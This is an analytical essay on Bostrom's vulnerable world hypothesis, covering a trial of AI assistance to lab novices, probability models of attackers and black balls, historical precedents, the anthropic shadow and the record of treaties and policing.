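Iraq's nuclear programme is a test case. It began in the mid-1970s with plenty of money and bought advanced equipment from companies in several Western countries, but by 1991 it still had no bomb. Israel's bombing of its reactor in 1981 was one reason, but MacKenzie and Spinardi also report that a "lack of skilled personnel" hampered both the production of fissile material and the design of the bomb. The Iraqis needed time to learn how to use the machines they had bought together.

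Buying one machine may help a novice very little. Suppose a project has five stages and a novice has a 50 per cent chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is about 3 per cent. A machine that guarantees success at one stage raises this only to about 6 per cent. But if better tools raise the chance at every stage to 90 per cent, the chance of finishing is about 59 per cent. Deskilling may therefore seem harmless for a long time and then matter a great deal once it has reached the last difficult stages.

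Ease of misuse also depends on who keeps the skill, which supports Bostrom's proposal that a few companies sell DNA synthesis as a service rather than sell the machines. Either way, the customer no longer needs to know how to make DNA, but a company that provides a service can check each order and refuse it, which a company that has sold a machine usually can't do. The commercial arrangement could therefore make misuse much harder while leaving legitimate use almost as easy. This is good evidence for the critics' claim that ease of misuse isn't in the device. It also shows how quickly a society could make misuse easier by changing what companies are allowed to sell.

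### A trial with 153 novices

Artificial intelligence might turn a different kind of expertise into a product, namely the advice an experienced colleague would give. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this with a randomized trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent the work of making a virus. Half could use the internet but no AI chatbots, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

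The main measure was whether participants completed the three tasks at the core of the sequence. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). The difference is far too small to show that AI made people worse, and the numbers are also too small to rule out an effect. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it.

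Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of about 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes no effect and even a lower success rate with AI. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The group with AI did have higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

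Some of the less formal findings also suggest that practical skill was the obstacle. Participants in both groups named YouTube, where they could watch somebody do the work, as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people who had AI came to think it less useful, while people without it became more convinced it would have helped them.

Of the 153 novices, 9 succeeded, almost 6 per cent. Critics of the hypothesis can point out that the rest failed even though the organizers supplied a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would first have to obtain. Defenders can point out that the nine succeeded in a single summer without a teacher. The success rate is not an estimate of how many people could make a weapon. The tasks did not require secrecy or the weapons-specific expertise that took Soviet specialists five years to acquire. But the participants worked alone, and a real group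 could share the tasks.

The trial ran from June to August 2025 with the models available then. By October 2026 AI companies had released much more capable ones, so the result is a baseline and not a measurement of what current systems can do. Better models would probably help most where the older ones made mistakes, such as recommending the wrong materials. It is less clear whether they can also replace the experience of watching and practising.

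### The willing and the able

The expected number of people willing and able to cause devastation is the world's population, times the share who are willing, times the share *of the willing* who have the skill. The two sides of this dispute disagree about one of these three factors.

Bostrom's figure of one willing person in a million gives 8,000 people out of 8 billion. If one in 10,000 of them has the skill, the expected number who are both willing and able is 0.8. If each has the skill independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 1 − e<sup>−0.8</sup>, or 55 per cent. The table shows how this changes with the share who have the skill.

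| Share of the willing who have the skill | Expected number willing and able | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.08 | 8 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 55 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 | Over 99.9 per cent |
| 1 in 20 | 400 | Practically certain |

How far the skill barrier has to fall to threaten civilization depends on the weapon. If a single release of a pathogen can kill billions, the dangerous part of the table is near the top. When the share of people with the necessary skill rises from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, the chance that somebody is willing and able goes from roughly even to nearly certain. If each attack kills three million people, it takes 400 successful attacks to reach Bostrom's threshold for civilizational devastation. The same tenfold rise adds about seven possible attackers, who could do terrible harm but come nowhere near that threshold.

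Near the top of the table, modest changes matter too. If AI multiplied the number of able people by 1.4, as the pooled estimate for a typical laboratory task might loosely suggest, the expected number of people both willing and able would rise from 0.8 to about 1.1, and the chance of at least one from 55 to about 67 per cent. The chance also grows over time. If a new set of 8,000 willing people replaced the old one every 25 years, the expected number over a century would be 3.2, and the chance of at least one would be about 96 per cent. These are the chances that such a person exists, and that person might still fail, get caught or change their mind.

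The calculation applies the share of skilled people in the whole population to the people willing to misuse the technology. This is correct only if skill and willingness are independent, and there are good reasons to doubt that.

People willing to misuse a technology may be less likely to have the skill it requires. Advanced skill usually takes years of patient work in institutions, where teachers and colleagues might notice that someone was disturbed or violent. People with such careers also have more to lose. If willing people are a tenth as likely as others to have the skill, the expected number of people with both falls from 0.8 to 0.08.

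But people willing to cause destruction can also look for the skill they need, as Aum did when it set its scientifically trained members to work on weapons. Somebody with no interest in destruction might supply a missing skill for money, or without knowing what it was for. And some people have the skill before they become willing to misuse it. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, although other scientists have questioned parts of the evidence. If willing people are ten times more likely than average to have the skill, the expected number of people with both rises to 8.

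A plausible correlation in either direction therefore changes the answer as much as a tenfold change in the skill barrier. Nobody has measured the correlation, and it may differ between technologies. The number of willing people could also change from 8,000. Judging by the biological programmes, the correlation is probably negative for weapons that need a large, well-run team, because people who want to destroy civilization are rare and would find it hard to recruit one another in secret. This protection would weaken if better tools let one person do the team's work.

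### Contingent facts about the world

How dangerous a technology is depends on other circumstances besides the skill of its users. Nielsen uses "recipes for ruin" to mean simple, easily executed recipes for enormous destruction that are almost impossible to govern. He at first supposed that whether such recipes exist depends on the laws of physics and a civilization's level of technology. He now thinks it also depends on facts about the world that could have been different. For example, whether something can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems can respond to it.

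Measles was a common childhood illness in nineteenth-century Europe. When much the same virus reached Fiji in 1875, it killed at least a fifth of the population, who had not been exposed to it in the same way and had no immunity. That share is above the 15 per cent that Bostrom sets as the threshold for devastation, although only on the scale of one group of islands.

Nielsen also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen a fire. But magnesium burns so hot that it can take oxygen from carbon dioxide. Anyone who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. On Earth, the same knowledge is harmless enough to teach in schools. The inhabitants would have little reason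 to suspect the danger until they understood the chemistry, and by then starting the fire would be trivial.

These examples support the critics' objection to the wording of the hypothesis, since no technology is easy to misuse or destructive in itself. Bostrom can accept this with only small changes. His definition already refers to the semi-anarchic default condition, and he could add the skills, supplies and immune systems of the time. He also counts techniques and procedures as technology, so a kit or training method that removes the need for skill is another ball from his urn of inventions. The hypothesis would then be that technology and circumstances will at some point combine to make the devastation of civilization extremely likely.

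Judging whether that is likely would then take more than a survey of possible inventions. A forecaster would also have to predict who will be able to use them and what state the world will be in. People can partly choose those circumstances. A country that vaccinates quickly and ventilates its buildings well makes many possible pathogens less destructive, including ones that nobody has thought of. Nielsen's inhabitants would find it harder to reduce their danger, because they could not clear away the sand.

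## Weigh the absence of a historical precedent

The past is easier to examine than the future, because nobody can predict very well who will be able to use future inventions or what state the world will be in. People have made tools for far longer than they have kept records, and no civilization seems to have destroyed itself with something it invented. Some critics conclude that nobody should be confident in the hypothesis, because there is no case to study. Others make the much stronger claim that no technology would destroy the civilization that invents it, because such a technology would have turned up by now.

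Bostrom can accept the weaker conclusion, since he leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but the stronger one contradicts him. It amounts to what Nielsen calls the "Friendly World Hypothesis", that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. Nielsen treats this as only a rough opposite of Bostrom's claim, with other positions in between, so a reader can reject both.

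Experts have been wrong when they inferred from the lack of a precedent that something could not happen. Nielsen recalls Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff of the American armed forces at the end of the Second World War, who said that the atomic bomb would never go off, "and I speak as an expert in explosives". Leahy had taught physics and chemistry at the naval academy in Annapolis and had long experience of the navy's weapons. But those weapons all used chemical explosives, so his experience did not cover nuclear weapons. Nielsen adds that the bomb seems absurd to anyone who doesn't know the physics, because it brings together two inert lumps of material that a person could carry.

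### What Bostrom calls luck

Bostrom writes that humanity has not drawn a black ball because "we have just been lucky". Ćirković's reply that luck is hard to prove has some force, because proving it requires showing that things had a substantial chance of going badly. If a man crosses a motorway blindfolded and arrives unhurt, his safe arrival doesn't show whether he was lucky because the road was busy, or only reckless because the police had closed it that morning.

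The claim that humanity has been lucky also can't serve as evidence for the hypothesis. If the urn contains no black ball, nobody needed luck to avoid drawing one, so anyone who makes the claim has already assumed that black balls exist, or at least probably do.

Bostrom has better evidence of recklessness. In 1933 no physicist could have ruled out an easy way to make a nuclear explosion, and nobody was checking for one before doing the research. Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, a popular version of the argument, describes people as lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make. The laws of physics were already fixed, so people were lucky only in that the answer they didn't know turned out to be safe. This is a good reason to check more carefully in future, but it doesn't show whether there are any dangers for the checks to find.

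### Rapa Nui and the Americas

The best-known candidate for a precedent is Rapa Nui, also called Easter Island. In a note, Bostrom mentions its people and the Ancestral Puebloans of Mesa Verde, in Colorado, as local populations whose own practices may have contributed to their demise. He relies on Jared Diamond's 2005 book *Collapse*, in which both peoples cut down their forests and their environments then collapsed. If Diamond is right, Rapa Nui resembles a small Type-2b vulnerability, because each family gained by felling a few more trees and together they ruined the island.

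Geneticists have since found strong evidence against the collapse. In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Víctor Moreno-Mayar and colleagues analysed the genomes of 15 Rapanui people who had lived between about 1670 and 1950. A population crash leaves descendants with detectably less genetic variety for many generations. The team compared the genomes with simulated histories and rejected a severe crash in the 1600s, when the collapse supposedly happened. The population seems to have grown until the 1860s, when Peruvian slave raiders carried off about 1,500 islanders and smallpox followed. By 1877 only about 110 people remained.

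An analysis of fifteen genomes could miss a smaller or shorter decline. The island certainly lost its palm forest, but its people survived, so it is a better example of adaptation than of self-destruction. Mesa Verde is a weak case too. Its inhabitants moved south during a long drought in the late 1200s, and today's Pueblo peoples are their descendants.

Bostrom says that the European inventions that made ocean travel and distant conquest possible could count as a black-ball event for the indigenous peoples of the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. Alexander Koch and colleagues estimated in 2019 that about 56 million people in the Americas, some 90 per cent of the population, died between 1492 and 1600. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. The share who died in the Americas was six times that, but the deaths amounted to roughly a tenth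 of humanity, which is below the threshold.

The ships fail as an example of a black ball because they made the civilization that invented them richer. Technology was also only part of the cause of the deaths. Ships brought the two populations together, but most of the victims died of natural diseases such as smallpox, and forced labour and displacement made the epidemics worse.

Still, the case is more relevant than the definition of a black ball suggests. The hypothesis requires only that somebody attain the capability and that civilization suffer the consequences, whether or not the inventors are among the dead. Today a pathogen from one country's laboratory could reach every other country within days, so a society is little safer if the dangerous invention was made elsewhere. The catastrophe is evidence that technology can help to wreck a whole society. It is weak evidence that a technology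 could wreck the whole world, because the peoples of the Americas lacked an immunity that almost everyone alive now shares to some degree. That immunity might not protect people against a newly engineered disease.

Bostrom also draws more distant parallels. He thinks that the technological superiority of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals and Denisovans, which would be another case of inventions made elsewhere. He also suggests that other species provide examples of self-destruction if we treat evolutionary adaptations as inventions. A species that adapts to a narrow niche may permanently lose the traits it would need to live elsewhere, then die out when the niche disappears. These examples show that a change can be useful for a long time before it proves fatal, though people, unlike natural selection, sometimes look ahead.

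His wide definition of technology includes ideologies, so it allows a more unusual possible precedent that he does not mention. In 1856 and 1857, many Xhosa people in southern Africa, under pressure from British conquest and a cattle disease, followed a prophecy by killing their cattle and destroying their grain. Historians estimate that they killed about 400,000 cattle and that some 40,000 people starved. This may be the nearest thing on record to a society wrecked by one of its own ideas. However, hardly anyone who asks for a precedent has this kind of case in mind, and the British had already done much of the damage.

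### Nuclear near misses

A catastrophe that almost happened might also count as a precedent. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and told his superiors so. He was right, but he had only minutes to decide and couldn't be sure.

A nuclear war in those decades could well have passed Bostrom's threshold. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans, later wrote that the military's estimates for 1961 implied about 600 million deaths, roughly a fifth of the world's population.

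Scholars disagree about how close the United States and the Soviet Union came to nuclear war. Bostrom cites a 2013 estimate by Carl Lundgren, based on a dataset of near misses, which puts their chance of avoiding it below 50 per cent. He also cites President Kennedy's belief that the Cuban missile crisis had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of leading to war. But he notes that Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, prominent scholars of international security, hold that the probability of nuclear war has always been very low.

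Both sides can agree on the number of near misses and still draw opposite conclusions. Suppose there were 20 serious incidents. The chance of getting through all of them without a war was about 49 per cent if each had a 3.5 per cent chance of ending in war, and about 98 per cent if each had a 0.1 per cent chance. Nobody can observe the chance for a single incident, because each one happened once and ended peacefully. A pessimist thinks everything depended on Petrov, while an optimist thinks he was very reluctant to believe that a war had begun, as most people in his position would be.

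The long peace does little to settle the argument. If a reader starts out thinking that a history with a 50 per cent chance of peace and one with a 98 per cent chance are equally likely, the fact of peace lowers the probability of the more dangerous history from 50 per cent to about 34 per cent.

The dispute matters a great deal because the hypothesis sets no date. An even chance of surviving the 42 years between the first Soviet bomb and the end of the Soviet Union corresponds to a risk of about 1.6 per cent a year. At that rate, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for 300 years is below 1 per cent. If Lundgren's estimate is right and the risk stays at that level, a technology that already exists will make devastation extremely likely. Treaties and better communication between governments may reduce the risk. Still, of all the historical evidence, the near misses come closest to supporting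 Bostrom, and they make his remark about luck somewhat more concrete. Lundgren at least tried to measure how likely the bad outcome was, which is what Ćirković asks for.

### The urn as a calculation

The urn metaphor invites a calculation, since statisticians have studied draws from urns for more than two centuries. Suppose that an unknown share of the balls is black, and that before the first draw every share from 0 to 100 per cent seems equally likely. Statisticians call this starting assumption a uniform prior. The chance that the first *n* balls are all harmless is then 1/(*n* + 1), and the chance that the first *n* + *N* are all harmless is 1/(*n* + *N* + 1). Dividing the second figure by the first gives the chance that the next *N* balls are harmless, given that the first *n* were:

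(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *N* + 1)

In *The Rule of Succession*, Zabell (1989) traces this reasoning back to the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. He shows that the formula is the same when people draw balls from a finite urn without putting them back, as in Bostrom's picture.

If humanity has drawn 1,000 harmless balls and will draw 1,000 more, the formula gives a probability of 1,001/2,001 that all the new ones will be harmless, and so about a 50 per cent chance of at least one black ball. As the number of future draws, *N*, grows, the chance that every ball is harmless falls towards zero, so a black ball becomes certain in the long run however many harmless ones people have already drawn.

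Applying the same formula to sunrises gives a reason for caution about this result. Laplace took recorded history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, with a sunrise on each day. Zabell calculates that the chance of a sunrise on every day of the next 4,000 years is then 0.56. Anyone who trusts a uniform prior must accept a 44 per cent chance that the sun will fail to rise at least once in that time.

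The strange result arises because a uniform prior spreads belief over infinitely many possible shares of black balls and gives no weight of its own to the share being exactly zero. Zabell points out that this prior is not neutral, because it amounts to certainty that the urn contains some black balls. No number of harmless draws can overturn that certainty, so the calculation reaches Bostrom's conclusion because the prior already assumes it.

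Dorothy Wrinch and Harold Jeffreys suggested the remedy in 1919: give "exactly none" some weight from the start. Suppose a reader gives it a weight of one half and spreads the other half evenly over the remaining shares.

1. If there are no black balls, 1,000 harmless draws were certain. If the share is anything else, on the even spread, they had a chance of 1 in 1,001.
2. After the draws, the weight on there being any black balls therefore falls from one half to 1 in 1,002.
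3. Even if there are some, the chance of drawing one in the next 1,000 attempts is about 50 per cent, as before.
4. The overall chance is 1/1,002 × 1,000/2,001, or about 0.05 per cent.

Both readers have watched the same 1,000 draws, yet one thinks a black ball is a thousand times more likely than the other does. If the drawing never stops, the gap is wider still, because the first reader is certain that a black ball will come out and the second puts the chance at about 0.1 per cent.

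The figure of 0.05 per cent, which a critic might like to quote, is also misleading. A prior that spreads belief evenly over every possible share of black balls puts 99 per cent of it on urns in which more than one ball in 100 is black. A thousand harmless draws easily rule out those urns, and nobody argues that black balls are that common. The serious possibility is that black balls exist but are very rare. The table shows how a reader's beliefs change if they start by giving equal weight to an urn with no black balls and an urn with one particular share of them.

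| Share that is black, if any are | Chance of 1,000 harmless draws | Belief in black balls after those draws | Chance of drawing one in the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.004 per cent | 0.004 per cent | 0.004 per cent |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37 per cent | 27 per cent | 17 per cent |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 per cent | 47.5 per cent | 4.5 per cent |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99 per cent | 49.7 per cent | 0.5 per cent |

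The clean record practically rules out that one in 100 balls is black, but it hardly affects the probability that one in 10,000 is. If the share is one in 10,000, the danger in the near future is small. But if there are any black balls and invention never stops, somebody will eventually draw one, so the third column also gives the probability that this ever happens, which is the probability Bostrom's hypothesis is about.

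A reader needs a reason from outside the historical record to give substantial weight to the possibility that the urn has no black balls. Zabell quotes the economist Francis Edgeworth, who said that a generalization needs some initial probability "obtained from some other source than the instances examined". Astronomy gives us such a reason to expect the sun to rise. A similar reason for technology would have to be some principle of physics or biology that keeps mass destruction difficult.

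The cost of energy does not guarantee that highly destructive weapons will be hard to make. Nielsen calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne nuclear explosion would cost only around $50,000 at wholesale electricity prices. He also cites an estimate that an American B83 bomb costs about $8,000 per kilotonne in 2023 dollars, including its development. Large destructive forces are therefore cheap for a state that has the materials and the skill. Materials and skill are real obstacles, but nobody has shown that they must be obstacles for every weapon that people might invent.

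### Why later inventions are different draws

The calculation also treats a stone axe and a DNA synthesizer as two balls from the same urn. Zabell explains that this is legitimate only if the draws are exchangeable, which means that any order of the same results is equally likely. A black ball would then have to be as likely to appear among the first 100 inventions as among the latest 100.

No Stone Age tool could have killed 15 per cent of humanity, because people lived in small groups scattered over several continents, and most groups had never heard of one another. The harmlessness of the hand axe is therefore no evidence about what a modern laboratory might produce. Suppose that only 20 of the 1,000 past inventions had enough reach to devastate the world, and that 20 more with the same reach will follow. The reader with a uniform prior still gets about a 49 per cent chance of a black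 ball. For the reader who gave a probability of one half to there being no black balls, the chance rises from 0.05 per cent to about 2.2 per cent.

The danger can also rise without showing in a long record of harmless draws. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of drawing a black ball starts at one in a million and doubles after every 100 draws. There would be about a 90 per cent chance of drawing no black ball in the first 1,000 draws, but about a 50 per cent chance of drawing at least one in the next 300.

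The trend might run the other way, since harmless inventions such as vaccines can make later ones less dangerous. A critic who believes that our means of protection are improving faster than our means of destruction can use this argument, but needs to support it with evidence about protection, since the number of harmless inventions so far doesn't show which is improving faster.

### The anthropic shadow

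Another difficulty is that a catastrophe that killed everyone would have left nobody to record it. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that this makes the world look safer in the historical record than it is. They were concerned mainly with natural disasters, such as supervolcanic eruptions. Bostrom is the proponent of the vulnerable world hypothesis, and one of his two co-authors is among its critics.

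Ćirković and colleagues' simplest example supposes that a disaster has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a given period, and that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 would escape the disaster and 500 would suffer it, with people surviving on 50 of those. Historians would therefore exist on 550 planets, and only 50 of them, about 9 per cent, would have the disaster in their past. The true probability is 5.5 times as high. This ratio grows without limit as survival becomes less likely, and they conclude that "we should have no confidence" in estimates from history for events that would certainly extinguish humanity.

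Applied to technology, this would completely undermine the strong objection. If an invention had destroyed everyone, nobody would be here to discuss it, so our survival would be no evidence of safety.

Thomas (2024) disputes the inference in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*. He agrees that people who have survived will usually find fewer disasters in their past than the true risk would suggest. But survival is itself evidence that the risk is low, and in his model the two effects cancel out.

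Suppose, for example, that dangerous planets and mild planets are equally common at the start. The chance of a disaster in each period is one half on dangerous planets and 1 in 11 on mild ones. The chance of surviving any one disaster is again 10 per cent. The people on one planet look back over 22 periods and find two disasters.

- Two disasters in 22 periods is what survivors on a dangerous planet would typically find, and more than survivors on a mild one would expect. By itself this favours the dangerous kind by about 15 to 1.
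- But about 15 per cent of mild planets still have people after 22 periods, compared with about two in a million dangerous ones. This favours the mild kind by about 79,000 to 1.
- Together, the evidence favours the mild kind by about 5,000 to 1.

The historians should therefore conclude that the risk is near 1 in 11, the frequency they observed. Almost no survivors live on a dangerous planet, though Ćirković and colleagues would be right about what those survivors see.

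Thomas supports this with a story about Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's past from a planet that was never at risk. Nobody would say that her survival distorts her evidence. Jack, on Earth, has practically the same evidence about eruptions, so he should reach the same estimate. Jack couldn't have found a fatal eruption in his past, but Thomas argues that what a person should believe depends on the evidence they have, not on the evidence they might have had.

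A defender of the shadow might compare Jack to someone who fishes with a six-inch mesh net and catches only big fish. The catch is no evidence about small fish. Thomas answers that this depends on why the net has big holes. If somebody designed it to catch every fish in the pond, the holes are good evidence that there are no small ones. Similarly, if people still exist after a very long time, that is evidence about how dangerous their planet is.

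Thomas's argument rests on a contested view about how to reason when a chance event affects how many observers there will be, and he expects disagreement. Even so, he seems to have the better case, because accepting the shadow would mean ignoring a known fact that is much more likely on a safe planet than on a dangerous one.

The outcome matters less for the vulnerable world hypothesis than it first appears, because Bostrom's threshold for devastation leaves up to 85 per cent of humanity alive, and the survivors would know what had happened. The Black Death may have killed more than 15 per cent of the world's people in the fourteenth century, and historians have written about it ever since. If technology had caused a disaster that large, there would be a record, so a defender of Bostrom can't explain the lack of a precedent by saying that no one survived to record one. The anthropic shadow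 could matter only for the version of the hypothesis that sets the threshold at extinction.

Thomas's conclusion also helps critics less than they might hope. He discusses an estimate by Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall of the natural risk of human extinction. Humanity's survival for about 200,000 years is a million times more likely if the annual risk is one in 100 million than if it is about one in 14,000. That is strong evidence about asteroids and volcanoes, which have been a danger throughout that time. But nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years. If they carried a 1 per cent risk of devastation every year, the chance of avoiding it so far would still be about 44 per cent. The record is even shorter for technologies newer than the bomb.

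### What a deliberate search can find

Another argument from survival relies on nature as well as human history. It holds that if an easy route to disaster existed, the disaster would have happened by accident long ago. Nielsen discusses this argument using Ice-9, a fictional form of water from Kurt Vonnegut's novel *Cat's Cradle*. Ice-9 is solid at room temperature and freezes any ordinary water it touches, so a single crystal could freeze the oceans. Water molecules have been colliding on Earth for billions of years without producing Ice-9, which might suggest that it's impossible.

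Nielsen finds this reasonable in some respects but sees a serious gap. The number of ways to arrange water molecules grows exponentially with the number of molecules, and random collisions have produced only a tiny fraction of them. A person who understands water well would instead use that knowledge to search where a dangerous arrangement is most likely to be.

A combination lock shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a lock has 40 dials with ten digits each, and a machine tries a billion random combinations every second. After four billion years it would have tried about one in 80 trillion of the combinations. A thief who can hear a click when a dial reaches the right digit needs at most 400 tries. The machine's failure shows that the lock is hard to open by chance, but it is almost no evidence about whether the thief can open it.

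Nielsen argues that new weapons generally come from better understanding and seldom from accident, though he doesn't suggest that Ice-9 or easy nuclear weapons are likely to exist. The inhabitants of his magnesium-sand planet could have had a perfect safety record until the day of the fire.

The argument from nature is much stronger when the same kind of event has already occurred naturally. Physicists who worried that a particle accelerator might cause a catastrophe could point to cosmic rays, which have produced higher-energy collisions throughout the history of the universe. (Ćirković and colleagues thought that one well-known version of this argument neglected the anthropic shadow, but on Thomas's account that neglect is not a flaw.) The argument works well for some Type-0 vulnerabilities, in which the disaster is an accident, but poorly for Type-1 vulnerabilities, because an attacker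 who designs a pathogen is looking for one that may never have evolved and that natural selection would not have favored.

### How far the record should move a reader

Evidence should change a reader's mind only to the extent that it is more likely under one rival view than another. Whether the world has no black balls or a few very advanced ones, nobody would have drawn one by 1900, so the history before then is almost useless for choosing between the two views. The record since 1945 is more informative, but it is short, and the nuclear near misses make it less reassuring than a simple count of wars.

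Suppose a reader starts by giving the hypothesis a probability of 50 per cent, split evenly between one in 100 inventions being a black ball and one in 10,000 being one. If all 1,000 past inventions count as fair draws, the absence of a black ball so far nearly rules out the higher rate, and the probability of the hypothesis falls to about 31 per cent. If only 20 count, it falls to about 48 per cent. The lower count is more realistic because so few past inventions could have reached the whole world. The lack of a precedent should therefore barely lower the reader's probability.

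Even if the probability of the hypothesis fell from 50 to 31 per cent, much of Bostrom's policy argument would remain. A commenter on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his statement that the strength of the reason for comprehensive surveillance and global governance is "roughly proportional" to the probability that the hypothesis is true. That fall would therefore weaken the reason by nearly two fifths, and a fall to 48 per cent would barely affect it. Neither fall would justify confidence that the hypothesis is false.

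The weak objection therefore holds. There is no clear case of a civilization that destroyed itself with its own technology, and people who speak as if a black ball were certain have no historical evidence for it. The strong objection fails unless the critic adds a reason to think that dangerous inventions are impossible or that defences will keep pace with them. That reason would have to come from studying particular technologies and the obstacles to misusing them. Astronomers once estimated the danger from asteroids largely by counting old craters, but there too, as Ćirković and colleagues note, direct searches for the asteroids are now more important.

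## Test the assumption that governance stays as it is

The fixed-governance objection is that Bostrom lets technology advance until it reaches a black ball, while keeping police forces, treaties and human motives roughly as they are now. Institutions are part of the defence against dangerous inventions, and they change. If they improve as dangers grow, a world with black-ball technology and today's governance may never exist, and a prediction about it would be of little use.

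The objection is too strong in that form, because governments in the easy-nukes story do respond, though only after several cities are destroyed. Bostrom assumes that institutions respond late, so the dispute should be about how late they respond.

Bostrom's broad definition of technology gives critics a stronger argument. It includes institutional designs, so "technological development continues" must mean that people go on inventing better ways to govern as well as better weapons. But people can invent an institution without adopting it. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control. Bostrom notes that most scientists on the Manhattan Project favoured proposals of this kind, but by then they had little influence. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

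### Policing

Technology is changing limited policing faster than any other feature of the default condition, and Bostrom agrees. He sees a much faster and more robust trend towards states that can monitor their citizens than towards effective global governance. Cameras, data storage and software that interprets video keep getting cheaper. He calculates that if watching one person cost about $140 a year, states could watch everybody for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He also thinks societies might drift into near-total surveillance without any great shock, because each step would be convenient for advertisers, parents or the police.

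Technology also helps people who want to hide. In 2016 WhatsApp turned on end-to-end encryption for all its users, so even the company cannot read their messages. Bostrom accepts that the trend is less clear online, but he adds that a camera worn around the neck would record the screen and keyboard, so the police would not need to break the encryption.

Governments have adapted in more ordinary ways too. Since the anthrax letters of 2001, American institutions that handle dangerous pathogens have had to assess whether employees are suitable for access. Bostrom points out that a bad actor can still look for a country with laxer rules, and that the rules still focus on samples of microorganisms even though information and techniques are becoming the main concern.

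The amount of policing needed depends on the weapon. Suppose all 8,000 members of the apocalyptic residual attempt an attack and the police stop 99 per cent of them. If the 80 who get through each kill three million people with an easy nuclear weapon, 240 million people die, which is a fifth of Bostrom's threshold for devastation. If each has a pathogen that could kill billions, a single success could pass the threshold. For a 90 per cent chance that nobody gets through, the police would have to stop about 99.9987 per cent of attempts. Surveillance could therefore improve for decades and still leave the world in the default condition as far as the pathogen is concerned.

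Better policing at home may make relations between states more dangerous. Bostrom observes that the bloodiest wars between states depended on the modern state's ability to tax, conscript and spread propaganda. He thinks stronger domestic surveillance might make arms treaties easier to verify, but that it could just as plausibly make a Type-2a vulnerability worse if states have no reliable way to settle their disputes.

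### Treaties

The record of global governance is more mixed. In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine have them, and Bostrom partly credits treaties and other efforts against proliferation. Almost every country has joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs before it joined in 1991. Technology also helped. From the 1970s, reconnaissance satellites let the United States and the Soviet Union count each other's missiles without sending inspectors, so both could accept limits that neither would have trusted before.

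Physics also made non-proliferation easier. Inspectors can visit enrichment plants and account for nuclear fuel, but they couldn't track every piece of glass and every battery. And the treaty has been weakest where a government badly wanted the bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

The Montreal Protocol is the best example of successful adaptation. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone layer. Governments signed the protocol in 1987 and later tightened it. Every member of the United Nations has joined, production of the main ozone-destroying substances has fallen by about 99 per cent, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed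 out, giving them a reason to join, and a fund helped poorer countries pay to phase out the substances.

Some producers still violated the ban on CFCs. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising, and researchers later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The emissions then fell. A few years of illegal production delayed the ozone layer's recovery only slightly, but a violation of that length might be fatal if the banned technology were a black ball.

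On the other side, Bostrom cites the failure to abolish nuclear weapons. Both superpowers accepted that the danger was real, and he estimates that countries spent well over $10 trillion on their nuclear arsenals. Yet decades of effort produced only what he calls limited disarmament. That description is a little harsh, since the number of warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to roughly 12,000 now. But that is still enough to devastate civilization, and New START, the last treaty that capped the American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026.

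Climate policy is his other example. Annual emissions of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels are more than 60 per cent higher than in 1990, two years before governments signed their first climate convention. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015 each country sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Governments have adapted somewhat even here. Several subsidized solar power when it was expensive, and manufacturers then learned to make it cheap.

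CFCs were easier to give up than fossil fuels. Fairly few companies made them, those companies could sell substitutes, and no country's economy depended on them. Most of the world's energy still comes from fossil fuels. The two cases suggest that states cooperate well when restraint requires little sacrifice and violations are visible. A Type-2 vulnerability would probably fail to meet at least the first condition, since Bostrom defines it by strong incentives to do harm.

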